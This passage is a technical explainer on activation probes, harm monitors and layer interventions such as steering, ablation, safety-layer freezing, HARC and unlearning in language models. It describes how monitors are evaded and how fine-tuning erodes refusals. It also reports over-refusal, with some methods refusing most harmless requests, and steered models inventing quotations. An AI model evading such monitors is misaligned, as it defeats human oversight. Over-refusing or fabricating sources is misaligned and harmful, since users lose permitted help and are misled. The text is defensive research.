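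The companies also monitor different tokens. Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send, while Anthropic's probe keeps scoring the exchange as the model writes its reply. Scoring during the reply can catch a request that looks harmless until the answer begins, but it complicates training, because each label describes a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may open exactly like a harmless one. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 during the shared opening.

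To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give position $t$, with average score $\bar{z}_t$, the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

in the loss. For three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless without penalty, as long as it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the most confident false alarm.

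Anthropic's previous system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate text classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Judging each reply together with its request seems safer. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against a single text classifier that saw the whole exchange. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in the second test, so the improvement could be luck.

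### More computation for hard cases

Most requests are easy to classify, so a monitor can save its effort for the uncertain ones. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms that capture combinations of activation values:

$$s_n(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_r \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

Here $z$ is the average activation over the prompt at one layer, and $\sigma(s_n)$ is the estimated probability of harm. The researchers fit the linear part first, then freeze it and fit the quadratic part, and so on, so the monitor can stop after any term. Suppose it stops as soon as the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 0.95, so the monitor stops there. A prompt with a linear score of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the monitor computes the quadratic term. If that term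 is −2.9, the probability falls to 0.08, and the monitor passes the prompt as harmless.

Oldfield and colleagues tested this on the WildGuardMix dataset, using 16 layers across four models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some categories of harm in some models, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe, but the gains elsewhere were smaller. Stopping early performed about as well as always computing every term and took only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

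The production systems pass hard cases to a separate language model instead. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. At Anthropic, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of both. Anthropic tested this system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. The probe sent on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal, whereas the 2025 system had refused 0.38%.

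If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, even a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that at most 1 in 5 refusals was correct. The true share of harmful requests in Anthropic's traffic may be quite different. A second stage helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Anthropic's tests, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so it makes sense to combine the probe with a text classifier.

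People who disguise their requests can evade activation monitors. Proposed defences include reading several layers, judging replies together with requests, adding a text classifier, training on more varied data and paying outside testers to find weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues tested attacks designed to defeat their detector, all succeeded against a single-layer version and at most 58% succeeded against the multi-layer version. In about 1,700 hours of testing Anthropic's full system, testers found one serious vulnerability, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

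### Refitting after fine-tuning

A probe's weights are specific to the activations the developer fitted them on. Anthropic fitted its experimental probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4 and its production probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it monitors. A model trained from scratch always needs a new probe, because its directions have no fixed relation to the old model's. Fine-tuning changes a model less, so the old probe may still work, but neither company reports how well an old probe performs on a newer version.

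The residual stream after layer 10 depends only on the text and the layers up to that point, so if fine-tuning changes only later layers, a monitor at layer 10 gives the same text exactly the same score and needs no refitting. A probe that reads all layers is affected by a change to any of them, which is a disadvantage for developers who update their models often.

After any other fine-tuning, the developer should run a fixed set of harmful and harmless texts through the new model and check both the AUC and the false-positive rate at the old threshold, because the false-positive rate can rise sharply while AUC stays the same. For example, harmless scores might follow a bell curve with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, so that a threshold of 0.2 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If fine-tuning raises the scores of all texts, harmful and harmless, by 1, AUC doesn't change but the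 false-positive rate rises to about 0.5%. At the earlier base rate, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 50.

In that case, a new threshold is enough. If the AUC falls, or the monitor catches clearly less at the corrected threshold, the probe needs refitting on new activations from the same labelled texts. If refitting at the old layer doesn't restore the results, a new layer sweep is worthwhile. The same check is sensible after a change to the system prompt or chat template, since the persona experiments showed that a prompt can shift a probe's scores without changing the model's weights.

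## Choosing the layers for an intervention

An intervention has to target a layer whose signal later layers still use. Probing each layer can show where a signal is readable, which is enough for choosing where to monitor, but it can't show whether later layers use that signal. To find a good layer for an intervention, a researcher has to change activations at several depths and see how the output changes.

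### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes the component of a residual stream activation $h$ that lies along a direction $v$. When $v$ has length 1, the formula that Shah and colleagues applied to their harm probes simplifies to $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$.

If the model's answer changes, later computation depended on something along $v$. If it doesn't, the model may not use the signal, or later layers may have restored it or used a copy in another direction.

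Ablation can distort the activations of texts that don't contain the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a harmless football report at (3, 0) had a projection of 1.8 on the violence direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation removes that projection and moves the report to (1.92, −1.44). Its violence score on the corrected readout (0, 1.25) then changes from 0 to −1.8. Setting the projection to its average over ordinary texts, instead of to zero, usually keeps activations closer to values the model normally produces.

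Activation patching, which Ferrando and colleagues used to trace facts about names, needs no direction. It copies one activation from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B:

$$h^{B}_{l,t} \leftarrow h^{A}_{l,t}, \qquad R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_B}{M_A - M_B}$$

Here $t$ is the token, $M$ is the model's score for A's answer minus its score for B's answer, and $R$ is the share of the difference in $M$ between the two runs that the copy restores. Suppose A is a question about Angela Merkel's birthplace and B is one about Emmanuel Macron's, with $M_A = 6$ and $M_B = -4$. Copying the layer 8 vector for the last token of the name from A into B might raise $M$ to 3.5, for an $R$ of 0.75. Copying it at layer 25 might give an $R$ of 0.04, because information about the birthplace has already reached the end of the prompt by then.

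Patching uses vectors from real texts, so it is less likely than steering to put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. But it copies the whole vector, so it can't show which direction in it matters. Patching the last token of the prompt after the last layer always gives $R = 1$, whatever the prompts are about, because that vector determines the next word.

Steering adds a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, v$$

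With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a residual stream vector of length 20, the intervention adds 4 units along $v$. If the output changes as expected, the model can respond to the direction, though it may not rely on it without steering. Adding a large vector in a random direction can also change the output, so a fair test includes a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

### Which of a probe's features matter

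A probe's direction can affect the output even when the sparse features closest to it matter little. Tiwari and colleagues separated the two at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where the model had to judge factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. Their probe direction $w$ told true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They scored every feature in the autoencoder's dictionary in two ways:

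$$c_i = w \cdot d_i, \qquad A_i = \text{mean}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

Here $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The first number measures how closely the feature's direction matches the probe's, and the second measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature's activation. The top 200 features by each measure had only 22 in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

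They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the stream, using $h' = h - \sum_i f_i d_i$:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output. The method in the top row finds the features responsible by considering both how strongly each feature fires, $f_i$, and how well it matches the probe. Only 3 of the 16 features it selected were also among the 16 closest to the probe's direction.

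The figures quoted near the start, 27% for shared features and 6% for probe-only ones, exaggerate the difference somewhat. The 27% comes from removing 54 features. With only 16 removed, taking out shared features flipped about twice as many answers as taking out the ones closest to the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Removing more features didn't always flip more answers. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126, because some of the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

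The ablation changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The ablated features seem to carry information about truth, because the ablation changed more right answers than a general push towards "False" would have. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips must have turned a right answer into a wrong one, and at least 70 of those were from "True" to "False". Before the ablation, the model answered "True" 710 times, and at most 322 of those answers were right. Flipping 86 of them at random would have changed at most about 39 right answers.

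Tiwari and colleagues chose layer 20 because probes worked best next to it and a ready-made autoencoder existed for it. They didn't compare it with other layers, so their results can't show whether layer 20 is a good place to intervene.

### Too early and too late

A simple model shows why depth matters. Suppose that layers 2, 3 and 4 of an eight-layer model each write one unit of a concept, and layers 5 to 8 each use it. Deleting the concept after some layer removes everything written up to that point, for every layer that has yet to use it:

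| Delete after layer | Units removed | Layers yet to use it | Units × layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A probe might perform equally well at any layer from 4 onwards, but deletion works best right after layer 4. This suggests trying interventions first near the start of the plateau in probe performance, rather than at its peak.

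In real models, later layers may write the concept again after a deletion, which makes early deletions even weaker. An early addition can fail because the direction doesn't yet have the meaning it has in later layers, or because later layers cancel it, as seems to have happened to the harm signal that Kompella and Mahajan injected into Sarvam-30B.

The safest way to choose a layer is therefore to test the intervention itself at every second or third layer, measuring the intended effect, the effect on unrelated prompts, and the effect of a random direction of the same length. The strength should be a fixed fraction of the length of the residual stream vector at each layer. That vector grows with depth, so the same absolute strength would change early layers proportionally more. As with probes, the final result should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the layer.

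### Steering a partisan direction

Tam chose layer 18 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by reasoning about this trade-off. The partisan direction has only begun to stabilise at layer 14, and no later layers can act on a change at the last layer, though it would still shift the scores for the next word directly. The argument is sensible, but Tam doesn't report steering at other layers, so we don't know whether layer 14 or 22 would have worked better.

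Tam gave the model 150 openings on contested political subjects and pushed the activations along the partisan direction by 15 to 30% of their length. This reversed the position expressed in some completions. The completion of "Medicare for All would" described comprehensive insurance for every American when steered left and a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. On a $15 minimum wage, the left-steered text cited an Economic Policy Institute study that found benefits for 41 million workers, while the right-steered text cited a Cato Institute study that found costs for families.

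The steered model also invented quotations from real people. It quoted the Republican politician Mo Brooks criticizing Medicare for All, with a made-up estimate of the tax increase, and Barack Obama warning against enlarging the Supreme Court. Tam could find no source for any of these statements. The speakers' politics usually matched the direction of the steering, which would make the inventions harder for a reader to spot.

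It is less clear that steering caused the inventions. Tam prints steered and ablated completions but no unsteered ones, and one of the ablated completions also has an invented byline. A small model asked to continue a political sentence may well make up sources without any steering. Counting invented quotations in unsteered completions of the same 150 openings would show whether steering caused them.

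Pushing along the direction also doesn't reliably produce the matching party's position. A push to the left produced the invented Obama quotation, which opposes enlarging the Court, a position more common among Republicans. With a push to the right, the completion about repealing Obamacare listed medical associations that oppose repeal. Tam describes the second case as a change of style rather than of position.

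Steering also affected questions that don't mention politics. When asked where to move in the US, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cities such as Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Advice on cars and home energy showed no clear partisan change. A developer who edits a political direction should therefore also test cultural questions that seem unrelated.

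Ablating the partisanship direction made the model's text about Bernie Sanders neutral, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative criticism. Tam offers three possible reasons: the model's lean may be spread through its weights, partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may rebuild it.

The choice of direction may also be part of the problem. Tam removed the fitted probe's direction, which separates the parties well, but removing it can leave much of the difference between them in place. In the earlier example with two entries, the class means differed by (2, 1), and the best readout put nearly all its weight on the less noisy second entry. Removing that readout's direction leaves almost all of the difference in the first entry, so a new probe still reaches an AUC of 0.64. Removing the difference of means instead makes the two class means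 equal, and a new linear probe then can't fit the labels better than a constant guess. The difference of means is therefore often the better choice for ablation, even when it is the worse detector.

Training new probes on the ablated activations would help distinguish these explanations. If a probe at layer 18 still predicts party, the ablation missed some directions. If the layer 18 probe fails but one at layer 25 succeeds, later layers have rebuilt the information.

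### Freezing safety layers during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an aligned model for a particular job can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing, during fine-tuning, the safety layers they had located with angles and scaled weights.

In one experiment, the training examples contained nothing malicious but had a format that tends to erode refusals. The table gives the share of 520 malicious requests that each model was willing to answer afterwards:

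| Model | Safety layers | Before | Safety layers frozen | Nothing frozen | Only earlier layers frozen | Only later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 42.7% | 65.8% | 33.7% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 58.9% | 71.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 87.7% | 65.6% | 58.7% |

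The last two columns control for the possibility that freezing any part of a model protects refusals because fewer weights can change. In Phi-3-mini, freezing 5 safety layers protected refusals far better than freezing 11 earlier layers or 16 later ones. Freezing the same proportion of neurons that earlier work had linked to safety barely helped in any of the four models.

Models with frozen safety layers scored within half a point of fully fine-tuned ones on Alpaca Eval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. They also scored similarly on the fine-tuning task, so they didn't keep refusing because they had failed to learn it. With ordinary training data, the rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose to 9.6% when the safety layers were frozen and to 44.4% when they weren't.

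This experiment is stronger evidence than the scaling experiments that these layers matter, though it still can't show whether they detect harm or prepare a refusal. The later layers could still change during training, yet the models kept refusing. Presumably, training on harmless data did little to weaken the later layers' response to the harm signal they still received from earlier layers.

Freezing the safety layers works less well when the fine-tuning data includes malicious examples. When Li and colleagues added malicious examples equal to 5% of the ordinary ones, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 7.9% of malicious requests with its safety layers frozen and 26.0% with nothing frozen. At 20%, it answered 68.3% with the layers frozen and 93.5% without. A developer who offers fine-tuning would therefore still need to screen customers' data.

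### Training harmfulness and refusal together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make a model refuse requests that it represents as harmful. In *HARC*, they train the model so that harmful requests activate both its harmfulness direction and its refusal direction. They compute these directions at the same tokens as Zhao and colleagues. They also compute a second pair from the first 32 tokens of replies, because disguised requests that look harmless at first can activate the harmfulness direction once the model starts to answer.

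In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar near layer 12 and separated most clearly in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, they stayed far apart through most of the model. This difference may explain why, in Zhao and colleagues' steering results, adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals far more often in Llama 3 than in Qwen2. Around layers 9 to 12 of a Llama model, adding the harmfulness direction may also push the model towards refusal.

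Chua and colleagues didn't train at layer 12. They wanted layers where the two concepts are separate but each looks the same in requests and replies, so they gave each layer the score

$$\big(1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1 - |\cos(v'_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|,$$

where the primes mark the directions from replies. This selected layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen. At those layers, the training loss for a harmful request is

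$$\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. If a disguised request has $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity. Further terms teach explicit refusals and keep the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original.

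Layers 25 to 28 would be late for steering, but a training loss applied there can change the weights of every earlier layer. Chua and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and their total of 84 million trained weights matches the count for adapters in all 32 layers of Llama. The best layer for a training loss may therefore be much later than the best layer for steering.

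The results for Llama-3.1-8B compare HARC with other protective methods. Circuit breakers and RepBend also train the model to represent harmful content differently. CAST adds a refusal direction at layers 15 to 23 during inference if the request meets certain conditions.

| Method | Harm score under attack | Harmless questions refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
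| Ordinary refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |

The harm score is an average across four kinds of attack. Chua and colleagues call it an attack success rate, but their appendix describes a judge's average rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. The capability score averages tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction-following and conversation. HARC gave the best balance of the methods in the table, and it had similar benefits in Qwen2.5-7B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became much safer and kept its capabilities, although it refused harmless questions slightly more often.

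Much of the gain came from refusal examples and the term that protects harmless replies, which together lowered Llama's average score on three of the attacks from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding the losses on the two directions lowered it further to 0.120, and using only the request tokens gave the same score. Chua and colleagues argue that the reply tokens are necessary to keep refusals of harmless questions low, but in Llama the difference was only about one question. The evidence is somewhat better in Qwen, which refused 2.6% of harmless questions with both kinds of token and 5.7% with request tokens alone.

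No version was trained at other layers, such as 12 or 18, so we can't know whether the layer score improves the result or whether most layers would work as well. HARC relies on an existing harmfulness signal, so it helps little when that signal is weak. For harmful requests disguised as programming tasks, it lowered the score only from 0.350 to 0.290.

### Reducing refusals of harmless requests

The same kind of editing can target mistaken refusals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, 2025) trained probes in three models to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes did this well, but they also classified as malicious the harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

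They conclude that the models can't properly distinguish those requests from malicious ones. This conclusion may be too strong, because they read only the last token of the input and removed every refused prompt from the ordinary examples. If that token belongs to the chat template, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the probe may have learned to predict refusal. The models might still represent the requests as harmless at each request's own last token.

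Their method trains the model to move its representations of harmful exchanges away from the original ones, while those for safe exchanges stay put. It gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble wrongly refused requests:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the example's cosine similarity to the average wrongly refused request, and $T$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $T = 0.5$, two examples with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 get weights of 0.23 and 0.77. Training therefore concentrates on clearly harmful examples and disturbs the borderline region less. A second change adds training examples in which the refusal comes after the start of a harmful answer, so the model has more context before it refuses.

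In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of harmless requests refused:

| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 13.7%, 40.3% | 7.5%, 45.2% | 8.6%, 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 46.1%, 13.5% | 9.3%, 37.5% | 12.2%, 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1%, 15.1% | 16.9%, 15.6% | 17.1%, 14.8% |

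Zhang and colleagues report only a small effect on general capabilities. In Llama, the method improved both measures. Mistral became much safer but refused more harmless requests, though far fewer than with circuit breakers. Qwen barely changed.

The training used middle layers in all three models, following earlier work, so a poor choice of layer might explain the result for Qwen. Chua and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They also found circuit breakers weak in Qwen2.5-7B, and neither stronger training nor moving the target from layers 10 and 20 to layers 9 and 24 fixed the problem. They tested only two pairs of layers, so other layers might still work better, but a setting that works in Llama can't be assumed to work in other models.

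### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning tries to make a model unable to give dangerous information, such as help with biological weapons, even if it no longer refuses. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method from 2024, does this by disturbing the activations at a chosen layer $l$. Its training loss has the form

$$\text{mean}\,\lVert h_l(x_{\text{hazardous}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{mean}\,\lVert h_l(x_{\text{ordinary}}) - h_l^{\text{original}}(x_{\text{ordinary}}) \rVert^2,$$

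where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect ordinary texts. The first part replaces the activations for hazardous texts with something close to noise, and the second keeps other activations where they were. Chua and colleagues describe the result as misdirecting the computation that follows.

The choice of layer affects what a loss that disturbs the residual stream can achieve. On the standard account of factual recall, MLPs in early and middle layers add what the model knows about a subject to the stream. Disturbing the stream before those MLPs deprives them of the input that triggers recall, but the loss doesn't directly train them to remove the knowledge stored in their weights. Disturbing it later leaves fewer layers that could undo the disturbance, but the earlier layers may still produce the knowledge in a form that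 a probe could read. In either case, the method may hide knowledge more than it deletes it, so a good result straight after training isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

Chua and colleagues tested whether related protections last by training protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples. HARC lost its protection after roughly 160 examples, about as soon as ordinary refusal training did. Circuit breakers, which change the whole residual stream at two layers, kept some protection until about 400. RepBend still resisted, but it had refused nearly everything before the test began. They suggest that a narrow edit is easier to undo because it leaves the rest of the model alone. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in training data and strength, and the test measured refusals rather than knowledge.

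Unlearning can also have severe side effects. NPO trains a model to forget harmful content without targeting a particular layer. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct from 13.7% to 2.6%, but the model then refused 89.8% of harmless test requests chosen to provoke mistaken refusals. A low attack rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

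A better test of an unlearning layer would compare several choices of layer. For each choice, the researcher would give the model exam questions on the hazardous subject and on a related harmless one, such as ordinary virology, then repeat both exams after further training on harmless texts. A layer is a good choice if the hazardous score stays near chance after that training and the virology score hardly drops.
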